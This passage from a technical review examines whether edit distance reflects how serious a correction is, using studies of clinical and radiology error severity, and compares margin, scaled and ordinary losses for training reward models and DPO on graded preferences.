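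Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or with authority. They checked a sample of the texts themselves and found that crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive writing. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. The correlation alone doesn't show whether people rate a text highly because it sounds confident or whether a text sounds more confident because it is good.

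Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, which may have made different mistakes from current models. *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, a paper from August 2026, reports a similar problem when language models do the judging: writing style sways their assessments of research ideas.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted small but serious errors in good answers to technical questions. In one example, a command to delete inactive users lost its condition and would have deleted every user. Other models then revised the answers with and without feedback about the error. The researchers selected cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the correct one 81% of the time when a small model had made the revisions, but 55% when a larger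 model had. In similar tests based on real users' complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. These two figures are less reliable because the automated check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human judgments.

A developer who asks a language model how much an edit improves a text may therefore get an answer that undervalues factual corrections, much as crowd workers' answers did.

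### Factual corrections, deletions and rewordings

Experts strongly prefer a corrected fact when the error was serious. This is the best-supported link between an edit's type and its importance, although a high win rate mainly shows how reliably experts choose the correct text. Most factual corrections are probably less important, since the physicians at Davis rated few of the errors they found as seriously harmful. Ordinary readers may show no preference for the corrected text if they can't recognize the error, even when the correction matters to them. For example, a patient who can't tell that 50 mg is an overdose would surely still want the right dose.

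Deletions are harder to judge, because editors and readers may want different things. Clinicians often condense drafts, and the professional writers in the LAMP study often cut unnecessary exposition. But Wu and Aji's crowd workers disliked short answers so much that their ratings imply a full-length answer with major factual errors would beat a correct answer half as long 58% of the time. The experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69% of the time. Those short answers probably contained less information, whereas Edit B removes only repetition, so readers might well accept it, though these studies don't show that anyone would feel strongly about it.

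In clinical notes, rewordings that keep the meaning usually reflect weak or personal preferences. GPT-5.5 labelled 89% of the non-clinical edits in Jeong's simulated data as personal, though its judgments of whether an edit was personal were unreliable. Wording matters more in literary writing because it is much of what readers value. The professional writers in the LAMP study usually preferred the edited paragraphs.

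Some edits look like rewordings but change what the text claims. Guo and colleagues found clinicians changing "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". Each edit adds only one word. A clinician may think that word keeps a false diagnosis out of the patient's record, but a crowd worker who favours confident writing may think it makes the text slightly worse.

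## How often does a very small edit fix a serious error?

A one-token edit can add "likely" to a diagnosis or correct a tenfold overdose. In two studies of radiology reports, about 7% and 12% of corrections fixed a serious error. Neither study gives the length of the corrections, so the share that were both serious and very small is unknown, but it was at most about 12% in either study. Such corrections are probably uncommon, but they are where edit distance is most misleading.

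### Errors that take one token to correct

Researchers who build proofreading tools have sorted such errors into classes. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines 12 types, developed with three radiologists, and uses GPT-4o to insert them into real chest X-ray reports. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) uses four broader classes: negation, left/right, interval change (such as an altered measurement) and transcription. Similar errors occur in translation, and in 2021 the WMT translation competition introduced a task on detecting "critical errors", which include reversed negations, wrong numbers and wrong names.

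The table also draws on two studies of medical conversations. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) examines speech recognition errors. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians change wording that expresses certainty in AI-drafted notes.

| What changes | Before | After | Edit distance (tokens) | Source |
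|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | no mild pain | some mild pain | 1 | Ellis and colleagues |
| Side of the body | right calcified pleural plaques | bilateral calcified pleural plaques | 1 | Rao and colleagues |
| Unit | 4.3 mm above the carina | 4.3 cm above the carina | 1 | Rao and colleagues |
| Name of a body part | not so | not throat | 1 | Ellis and colleagues |
| Certainty | likely | possibly | 1 | Zhou and colleagues |

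The first row is an illustration, GPT-4o planted the errors in the second and third, and the last two come from real transcripts and notes. The third row gives the distance from the tip of a breathing tube to the carina, where the windpipe divides. The correction changes one character, but a tube at 4.3 cm is in an acceptable position and one at 4.3 mm would be much too deep.

Many one-token edits don't matter. Rao and colleagues told GPT-4o not to count replacing "normal" with "unremarkable" as an error, because the meaning stays the same. That edit has the same distance as changing "left" to "right", so a low edit distance doesn't indicate a serious error any more than a high one does.

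Some small errors are easy for a reader to correct. Sun and colleagues give the example of speech recognition software writing "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion", a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A doctor would probably recognise the intended term. The more dangerous errors are likely to be those that leave a plausible sentence, such as naming the wrong side of the body or omitting "not", because nothing in the sentence prompts the reader to check it.

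### Clinical harm in transcribed conversations

Ellis and colleagues tested whether edit distance tracks harm. They compared what patients said in 42 consultations with the transcripts that speech recognition software produced. Half of the consultations were real follow-up calls after cataract surgery, conducted by an AI system, and half were mock appointments with a general practitioner. Two eye doctors read 298 of the patients' utterances in both versions. They judged whether someone who saw only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently, and if so, whether the clinical impact would be minimal or significant.

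The doctors gave the same label 79% of the time and then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the agreed labels with 28 automatic measures, after dropping 20 utterances that differed only in fillers such as "um". One measure was word error rate, which is the edit distance in words divided by the length of the correct text. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Some of the results, ignoring signs:

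| Measure | Correlation with clinical harm |
|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | 0.23 |
| BLEU, using sequences of up to four words | 0.13 |
| BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning | 0.23 |
| Best model for judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.42 |

Harm had only three levels, so a measure that gave each utterance a different value would score at most about 0.8, even if it separated the levels perfectly. A correlation of 0.21 is still weak, but edit distance was somewhat informative about harm. Utterances with significant errors had a word error rate about 15 percentage points higher than harmless ones, or one or two more words in an utterance of average length.

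The "not throat" error shows how the measures fail. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing, possibly from an allergic reaction, about swelling in the lips and throat. The patient answered "not throat" and said that the lips felt different. The software wrote "not so", which no longer rules out a swollen throat, and also added an "I". In another conversation, a patient who was asked about nausea said "been feeling fine actually", and the software wrote "it's sitting fine actually".

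Each transcript contains two word errors. The doctors rated the errors in the first as significant and those in the second as harmless. The first has a word error rate of 12% and the second 33%, because the patient with the swollen lips spoke a longer sentence. The dangerous transcript scored as more accurate on all 28 measures, including those designed to compare meaning.

Edit distance can mislead even when it isn't divided by length. The doctors' instructions include two made-up transcripts of the sentence "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty". One reads "Well it's painful", and the other reads "not painful, just bit gritty that's all". Each is five word edits from the original, so they have the same word error rate, but the instructions label the first a significant error and the second harmless.

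These results don't show how often small errors are serious in everyday use. The researchers left out perfect transcripts and added ones with high error rates, so the average word error rate in the sample was about 50%. Transcription errors may also differ from the errors language models make when drafting notes.

### How many corrections are serious?

Two radiology studies counted corrections by severity. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024), a radiologist in specialist training reviewed 30 draft reports on ten chest X-rays, choosing whether to keep, edit or delete each sentence and rating the clinical impact of any error. Two AI systems wrote 20 of the drafts, and a simple program produced the other ten by copying the report of the most similar X-ray on file.

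*RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 emergency scans of the abdomen and pelvis, each with a preliminary report by a trainee radiologist that a senior radiologist later revised. GPT-4o listed differences between the two versions, a radiologist checked and completed the list, and an experienced radiologist labelled each of the 255 resulting edits by type and severity.

| Severity | Abdulaal and colleagues (132 edited or deleted sentences) | RADAR (255 edits) |
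|---|---|---|
| None or negligible | 81 (61%) | 184 (72%) |
| Minor or moderate | 35 (26.5%) | 52 (20%) |
| Significant or critical | 16 (12.1%) | 19 (7.5%) |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the two studies used different scales and each relied mainly on one person's ratings. But in both studies, most corrections had little or no clinical importance. The clinic-note pilot at Davis had a similar result, with potentially serious errors in 5.3% of drafts.

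The few serious corrections can still account for much of the value of editing. If the edits in RADAR were weighted by the MQM penalties of 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, the 19 critical edits would make up 52% of the total points.

Many serious errors may take more than a small edit to fix. Two-thirds of the RADAR edits were additions, 22% were corrections and 11% were clarifications. If the critical edits followed the same pattern, most would add something the trainee had left out, which usually takes several words. Abdulaal and colleagues found that omissions and misclassified findings carried more risk than most other errors. A left/right error shows why edit distance can fail, but it may not be typical of serious errors.

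*Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* comes closer to counting small errors. Its two error-detecting models searched 55,339 real reports on patients with heart failure, and both flagged the same type of error in 606 of them. Two radiologists checked 200 of the flagged reports, 50 for each of the four error types. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one confirmed it in 163.

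Applying those rates to all 606 would mean that 0.5% to 0.9% of the reports contained such an error. This estimate is rough because the four classes were probably not equally common among the flagged reports. It is also likely too low, because each model missed 15% to 61% of the errors planted in test reports, depending on the model and the class, and a report counted only if both models flagged it. However, the study didn't rate severity, and some of the transcription errors may have been harmless misspellings.

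### Data that could settle the question

At least two datasets would let researchers compare edit distance directly with error severity. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFiSco-v0, which covers 60 chest X-ray studies, and introduces ReFiSco-v1, which covers 100. Radiologists went through AI-generated reports line by line, rewriting, deleting or adding lines. They also rated each error on a scale from "not actionable" to "emergent", the most urgent rating, so each corrected line has the original text, the correction and a severity rating.

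Huang and colleagues used the data to test whether language models could reproduce the radiologists' corrections and ratings. But anyone with access could also calculate the edit distance of each correction and see how it relates to severity. The radiologists tried to make as few corrections as possible, so personal style should affect the distances less than it does in ordinary editing.

The relationship between the size of an edit and the seriousness of the error might well be weak. Models trained on radiology reports often refer to earlier scans that they were not given, and radiologists have to remove these references. That can mean deleting a whole sentence, yet the researchers counted such errors as not actionable. Changing one token can reverse a finding, as in their example of "there is a focal lesion" and "there is no focal lesion".

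RADAR is less suitable for this comparison. A radiologist rewrote each difference between the two reports as a concise suggestion, so a suggestion may not be the same length as the original edit.

### How clinicians change words of certainty

Changes to words such as "likely" and "possibly" are common, but their importance is often unclear. Zhou and colleagues compared AI drafts with clinicians' final versions in 62,811 sections of clinical notes. They searched for 536 hedging terms, which three reviewers had labelled as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. The most frequent swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times.

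By this measure, when clinicians reworded sentences, they made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to add uncertainty. That would fit an earlier study in which some clinicians said AI drafts should hedge more by default.

The evidence for such a tendency is weaker than it appears from these counts. Clinicians replaced passages with longer ones, which had more room for every kind of word. The rate of hedging terms barely changed, from about 2.9 per 100 words in the replaced text to 3.0 in the new text. The list also contains 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so added text will tend to be counted as added doubt.

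The method can also miss real changes. It counts "likely", and presumably "possibly", as uncertainty terms, so the most frequent swap, between those two words, would register as no change. Its list of uncertainty terms also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with how sure a clinician is.

Nobody rated the severity of these edits. Changing "likely" to "possibly" could affect whether a patient gets another test, or it could be a matter of habit. The edit distance is the same in both cases, and so is the edit type, since both edits adjust the stated confidence.

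### Large edits that change nothing important

Edit distance can also be large when someone rewords or rearranges a text without changing its content. Huang and colleagues give an example from a report on a patient who had had coronary artery bypass surgery (CABG). The radiologist wrote "Stable post CABG with intact sternal wires". A language model wrote "Sternal wires from coronary artery bypass graft surgery are stable", which the researchers considered close in meaning. The edit distance is 10 tokens, the full length of the longer sentence. The sentences share three words, but their positions differ so much that matching them would not lower the Levenshtein distance.

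The researchers also had GPT-4 paraphrase a subset of the AI-generated reports, and radiologists checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Before paraphrasing, the AI reports had an average BLEU score of 0.42 against the radiologists' corrected versions. The paraphrased subset scored 0.07. Most of the measured overlap disappeared, although the clinical errors were the same.

Language models can make the same mistake as edit distance, though to a lesser degree. When Huang and colleagues gave two models pairs of reports with the same meaning and asked for clinically relevant corrections, the models should have made none. These are the average numbers of corrections per report:

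| Difference between the two reports | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Findings in a different order | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrased | 0.75 | 3.5 |

Both models had instructions to ignore differences in style. They labelled most of the unnecessary corrections as not actionable, so their severity ratings were more sensible than their counts. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

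### Do reward models notice small changes of content?

A reward model scores what a text says, so it could in principle give a corrected dose much more credit than a new phrasing. This requires its score to change a lot after a small change in content and hardly at all after a large change in style. RM-Bench tests for both with 1,327 questions about chat, mathematics, code and safety. *RightDiff* (2026) explains that the test sets deliberately planted errors against superficial polish, so a reward model does well only if it gives substance more weight than style.

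*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models with controlled changes to the prompt and changes to the style of the response, and found that 21 became unreliable under both. Changes to style caused more frequent and larger problems than changes to the prompt.

Other tests had better results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures whether reward models prefer responses that meet a particular user's requirements. When a language model paraphrased every response without changing its meaning, the reward models' preferences mostly stayed the same. However, one response in each pair meets the user's requirements and the other doesn't, which is usually a bigger difference than a missing "not".

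Giving paraphrases similar scores doesn't show that a reward model can detect small but serious errors, because a model insensitive to every small edit would do the same. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that rewording barely changed the scores from two reward models for step-by-step reasoning, but many answers with corrupted reasoning also kept high scores.

Models may do better when they are given both versions and told to look for harm. Ellis and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct and mistaken transcripts, along with detailed guidance that mentioned negation, doses and left/right errors. Its severity ratings matched the labels two doctors had agreed on in 45 of 50 test cases. The doctors' initial ratings had matched those labels in 47 and 40 cases.

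Grading severity was much harder in RADAR, where models had to check each proposed edit against the scan. The best result on the 153 real edits in the test set was 65%, while answering "negligible" every time would have been right for 76%. A developer who collects corrections from users has both versions of the text, as in the transcription study, but often has no independent record of what is true. A model can easily detect that "50 mg" became "5 mg", but it may need the patient's records to tell whether the edit removed an overdose or introduced an error.

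## How do reward models use the strength of a preference?

Developers can use a numerical score for the strength of each preference in two main ways when training a reward model. They can subtract a larger margin from the reward gap when the preference is stronger, or give strong preferences more weight. In most tests, one or both of these methods made reward models more accurate, typically by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Researchers have tried scores from human annotators, GPT-4 and other reward models. The formulas are the same whatever the source of the score.

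### The ordinary loss

Reward models usually train on the Bradley–Terry loss. If *g* is the reward gap, *r*(*x*, *y′*) − *r*(*x*, *y*), the loss for one pair and its gradient are

$$L=-\log\sigma(g),\qquad \frac{dL}{dg}=-\sigma(-g)$$

The derivative of log σ(*g*) is 1 − σ(*g*), which equals σ(−*g*), so training pushes each pair's gap upwards with a force of σ(−*g*). This force is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong, 0.5 when the gap is 0, and about 0.05 when the gap is 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong or only narrowly right, however strong or weak the preference.

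### A margin or a weight

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model whose loss includes a margin *m*, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(g-m),\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{margin}}}{dg}=-\sigma(m-g)$$

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(g),\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{scaled}}}{dg}=-m\,\sigma(-g)$$

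The margin loss treats a gap of *g* as if it were only *g* − *m*, so a strongly preferred text needs a larger lead before the push fades. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary push by *m*, which is like including the pair *m* times in the data. For a pair with a strength of 3, the pushes are:

| Reward gap | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
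| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 (narrowly right) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The gradient of the margin loss with respect to the reward difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude. When the model is badly wrong about a pair, the gradient is already close to 1 without the margin, so the margin adds almost nothing. The margin mainly keeps widening the reward gap after the model ranks a pair correctly, while the scaled loss has its largest effect on pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

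Suppose a pharmacist grades the three corrections to the warfarin instruction, giving 3 to the corrected dose, 1 to the deleted repetition and 0 to the rewording. With the margin loss and all gaps at zero, the pushes are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50, so the dose correction gets less than twice the push of the rewording. Once each gap reaches 3, it gets about ten times as much. With the scaled loss, the dose correction gets three times the push of the deletion when their gaps are equal, and the rewording gets none.

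Neither loss trains the gap to match the strength. With one label per pair, the best-fitting gap is infinite for any positive strength, and the gap a model learns depends on the other pairs and on when training stops. A squared loss, (*g* − *m*)², does train the gap to match the strength, because it penalises gaps both larger and smaller than *m*. Lambert lists REBEL as a method that uses reward differences in a regression loss of this general kind.

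The margin loss and the scaled loss can both change what a reward gap means. Suppose 90 of 100 judges prefer the corrected text. The ordinary loss gives a best-fitting gap of 2.2. If all 100 judges, including the 10 who disagree, grade the strength of their preference 3, the margin loss gives 5.1 and the scaled loss still gives 2.2. If the majority grade theirs 3 and the dissenters grade theirs 1, the scaled loss gives 3.3, because it weights each vote by its grade. A developer can't use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn a gap of 5.1 or 3.3 back into the share of judges who prefer the corrected text.

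Weighted votes partly address the problem that Whitfill and Slocum raised, in which two trivial improvements outvote the removal of one dangerous error. But in their example, removing the error is worth 500 times as much as each improvement in style, whereas grades from 1 to 3 would favour removing it by only 3 to 2. A third improvement in style would produce a tie.

### Which loss copes better with wrong labels?

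Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue for the scaled loss by comparing the size of the losses in typical cases:

| | Gap 1, strength 1 | Gap 1, strength 3 | Gap −3, strength 1 | Gap −3, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.31 | 0.31 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Margin loss | 0.69 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 6.00 |
| Scaled loss | 0.31 | 0.94 | 3.05 | 9.15 |

With a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the model has ranked the pair correctly, but the margin loss is still 2.13. They suggest that such a high loss could lead the model to move away from correct predictions. With a gap of −3 and the same strength, the model is confidently wrong about a strong preference, and the scaled loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss.

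The gradients support only part of this argument. At a gap of 1, the two losses have very different values but gradients of similar size (0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss), and both gradients widen the correct gap. Any damage would have to be indirect, because all pairs share the same model parameters and continuing to widen the gap on one pair can disturb others. The gradients do confirm the contrast on confident mistakes, where their size is 2.86 for the scaled loss and 1.00 for the margin loss.

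Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to be more robust to labelling errors, because annotators more often pick the wrong text when the difference is slight, and the scaled loss gives those pairs less weight. Suppose half the pairs have a strength of 1 and 30% of their labels are wrong, while the other half have a strength of 3 and 5% wrong labels. At the start of training, when every score gap is zero, wrong labels supply 17.5% of the total push with the ordinary loss, 16% with the margin loss and 11% with the scaled loss.

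This advantage depends on strong labels being more reliable than weak ones. If errors are equally common at every strength, weighting doesn't change their share of the total weight, and if they are more common among strong labels, weighting increases it. A label with a strength of 3 can have more influence under the scaled loss than under the margin loss, so a wrong one can do more damage. Anyone using strengths from a crude source, such as the size of an edit, therefore needs to check how common errors are at each strength.

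### Why Meta added the margin and then dropped it

For Llama 2, annotators chose the better of two responses and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered "unsure"). Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way. It tested two sets of margins for its helpfulness reward model:

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
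|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The average gain was half a point or less. For the pairs that annotators felt most strongly about, it was 1.3 to 1.6 points, and the Llama 2 team considered accuracy on these pairs the most important for improving the chatbot. The larger margin slightly reduced accuracy on the weakest preferences. With at most about 14,000 pairs in the test set, each average has a sampling error of at least 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than that, but the overall gain is still small enough to need replication.

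The margin also had the side effect of pushing scores towards the extremes, into a high cluster and a low one. The larger margin made this split more pronounced. This fits the gradient, which keeps widening gaps that are already large. *Llama 2* warns that the reinforcement learning stage, which trains the chatbot to earn high scores, can be sensitive to such a shift.

Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models because it helped less once there was more training data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. A large dataset may already show which differences matter, because the same kinds of strong preference recur in many pairs.

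Meta still used preference strength to filter its training data. Annotators graded each preference on four levels, and Meta trained both its reward model and its DPO stage only on pairs with the top two grades. This filter is an extreme version of the scaled loss, with a weight of 1 for strong preferences and 0 for weak ones. It also makes a margin less useful, because the grades of the remaining pairs differ by at most one level. Annotators gave these grades before they edited the chosen response, so the grades do not measure how much the edit improved it.

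### A direct comparison of the three losses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tested the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same human grades. Usually three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. They had to choose the better response and grade it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades, then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or the average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training, far fewer than Meta had.

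They trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. Some versions started from the ordinary chatbot. Others started from a model that had already learned to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings:

| Loss | Starting from the chatbot | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
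| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss gained 1.2 points in the first setting and 1.0 in the second, while the margin gained nothing in the first and 0.3 in the second. Only the scaled loss improved on the ratings model, which scored 93.0 before any further training.

These differences are less certain than they appear because the researchers used RewardBench both to select the models and to compare them. For each loss, they tried three learning rates and reported the saved version of the model with the best RewardBench score. The scaled loss also didn't improve every category. When training started from the chatbot, it raised the score on difficult conversations from 80.3 to 83.5 and on safety from 90.5 to 93.2, but lowered it on mathematics and code from 97.9 to 96.0.

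Removing pairs with widely differing grades helped as much as using the better loss. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues put those pairs back, the best scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, the same as the ordinary loss on cleaned data. A developer with several grades per pair can use them to discard unreliable pairs as well as to set weights.

A reward model can also predict the quality of each response instead of comparing responses, so that strength is the difference between two predictions. The ratings model takes this approach, and it performed about as well as the scaled loss did when starting from the chatbot. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a probability for every point on a rating scale. Adding labels of good, normal or bad raised its average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

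### Does the gain come from knowing the strength?

A margin that varies with preference strength shows the reward model which preferences are strong, but it also requires larger gaps between scores overall. Meta's test compared training with and without margins, so it can't separate these effects. A constant margin, which carries no information about strength, would have been a useful control.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, tried both kinds of margin. They first asked GPT-4 to grade pairs from a public dataset of human preferences on a four-level scale much like Meta's. Margins based on these grades raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's standard test.

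Their second method needs no grades. It uses the average reward gap in each batch of training pairs as the margin for every pair below that average. This margin reflects how well the model currently separates the pairs, and contains no outside information about how strong anyone's preference is. It still improved accuracy for all five models on all six datasets. The average gain was 2.1 points for the smallest model (410 million parameters) and 0.4 points for the largest (7 billion). So some of the benefit of margins, at least in small models, may come from requiring a larger reward gap, whatever the strength of the preference.

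That benefit seems to disappear in stronger models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared eight losses on a model with 27 billion parameters and a carefully filtered dataset of about 80,000 pairs. The ordinary loss had the best RewardBench score, 93.8, while two losses with a constant margin scored 93.3 and 92.3. These losses differ from Meta's in other ways, so they are not an exact control. But if constant margins don't help a strong reward model, any gain from graded margins in such a model more likely comes from the grades than from simply having a margin.

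### Strength estimated by other reward models

When a dataset doesn't grade the strength of its preferences, reward models can estimate it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. They defined the strength of a preference as the average difference between the rewards the ten models gave the chosen and rejected responses. The estimated strength is 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one provides it. It is 0.003 for a pair in which both responses ask what kind of running programme the user wants.

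About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, meaning the models tended to favour the rejected response even after being trained to prefer the other one. Many of those labels were probably wrong. The researchers sorted a separate set of pairs by estimated strength and asked GPT-4 to label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest.

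Using these estimates as margins improved accuracy, but the model still learned the errors. Accuracy on the original validation labels peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell, just as it did with the ordinary loss. Accuracy on labels from GPT-4 fluctuated. Performance was much steadier when Wang, Zheng and colleagues also reversed the suspicious labels or treated them as uncertain, and reinforcement learning with those reward models was more stable. The estimates were therefore more useful for finding wrong labels than for setting margins.

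One pair in the paper has an estimated strength of −5.86. Used as the margin in Meta's formula, that value would reduce the initial push on the pair from 0.5 to 0.003, so it is slightly puzzling that the margin didn't suppress the errors by itself. The formula printed in the paper puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it is a constant and has no effect on training, but this is presumably a misprint, since the paper reports a clear improvement from the margin.

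Whitfill and Slocum's objection to choice frequencies also applies to ensembles. The ten models were trained only on which response was preferred, so the average gap mostly measures how predictable the preference is. An edit that corrects an overdose could therefore get about the same strength as one that corrects a spelling mistake.

### Adding strength to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss contains an implied reward gap, and a margin fits there in the same way. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, call the margin an offset and the method ODPO. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets it out, the loss is

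$$-\log\sigma\big(g_\theta-\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y')-\text{score}(x,y)\big)$$

Here *g*<sub>θ</sub> is the implied reward gap, *f* is an increasing function and α controls how much the offset matters. The scores can come from human ratings or a classifier. Amini and colleagues found ODPO more effective than DPO on a variety of tasks, but noted that the right scale for the offset can depend on the task.

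The offset's scale matters because DPO measures the gap in log-probabilities. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, an offset of 3 corresponds to a log-probability difference of 30, so the corrected text must become about ten trillion times more likely relative to the draft than it was under the reference model before the push falls to one half. A long rewrite can spread that change over hundreds of tokens. In Edit A, the two texts are identical up to the dose, so most of the change has to come from one token.

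Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also applied their three losses to DPO, and the choice of loss made almost no difference. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% of comparisons, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On a harder benchmark, all three won between 52.6% and 52.9%. For this dataset, the training method mattered much more than whether DPO took strength into account, as reinforcement learning with their best reward model won 57.6% on AlpacaEval and 85.0% on the harder benchmark.

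### Strong preferences and noisy prompts

An annotator may give a low grade because two responses are about equally good, or because the prompt is too vague to judge them. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September, try to allow for both. They add a scale *q*(*x*) for each prompt, which is larger where judgments seem noisier, and combine it with the margin in two ways:

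$$\text{(a)}\;\; \frac{g_\theta}{q(x)}-m\qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\;\; \frac{g_\theta-m}{q(x)}$$

Either formula replaces *g* in the ordinary loss. With a gap of 4, a margin of 3 and a scale of 2, formula (a) gives −1 and formula (b) gives 0.5. Formula (a) raises the gap required for a noisy prompt, here from 3 to 6. Formula (b) leaves the required gap at 3 but makes the loss less sensitive to how far the actual gap is from it.

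Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses, which is too little to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. The researchers therefore divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. They use each model to calculate the implied gaps for the group left out of its training. They then train a small network to predict *q* from features of the prompt, with a larger scale where the gaps tend to fall short of the margins, and keep these scales fixed while training the final model. In the best version, which uses formula (b), they also divide each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response, because longer responses otherwise tend to produce larger gaps.

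They trained on graded preferences from the HelpSteer3 project and compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. A score of 50% means no improvement:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a margin for each grade | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SimPO (adjusts for length but ignores grades) | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Formula (a) | 56.9% | 53.3% |
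| Formula (b) | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Formula (b), adjusted for length | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The first row shows the effect of adding only a margin to DPO. Like Meta's test, this comparison can't separate the effect of the grades from the effect of demanding larger gaps. The smaller model gained nothing measurable, but the larger one did better than DPO, with a 95% interval of 51.4% to 58.2%. SimPO, which uses no grades, scored higher still on the larger model, so much of the best method's advantage may come from adjusting for length. The learned scale also contributed, since setting it to 1 for every prompt reduced the best 8B result from 65.3% to 56.6%.

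The judge in this test was a reward model, and the main results come from a single training run per method. The new method also did better with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On AlpacaEval, its 8B model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers 21.6% of the time after correcting for length, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 17.8% for the version with a constant scale. The new method needs more computation because it first trains five extra models.

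Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that the learned scale measures annotators' uncertainty, because it could also reflect a prompt's difficulty or errors in the auxiliary models. They prove that a single comparison cannot determine a prompt's scale, even if the comparison's margin is known exactly. Users' corrections usually provide only one comparison per prompt, so a developer can't tell whether a small gap means that the editor cared little or that the request was ambiguous.

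## Should edit distance set the margin or the weight of a training pair?

Edit distance probably shouldn't set either one. If a developer measured the strength of each correction by its size, the corrected overdose in the warfarin example would get the smallest margin and almost no weight. No published experiment seems to have tried this on human corrections, and the nearest evidence comes from work that treats edit distance as noise. Small corrections also cause a separate problem in DPO, where training can make both versions of a text less likely.

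### Margins for the three corrections

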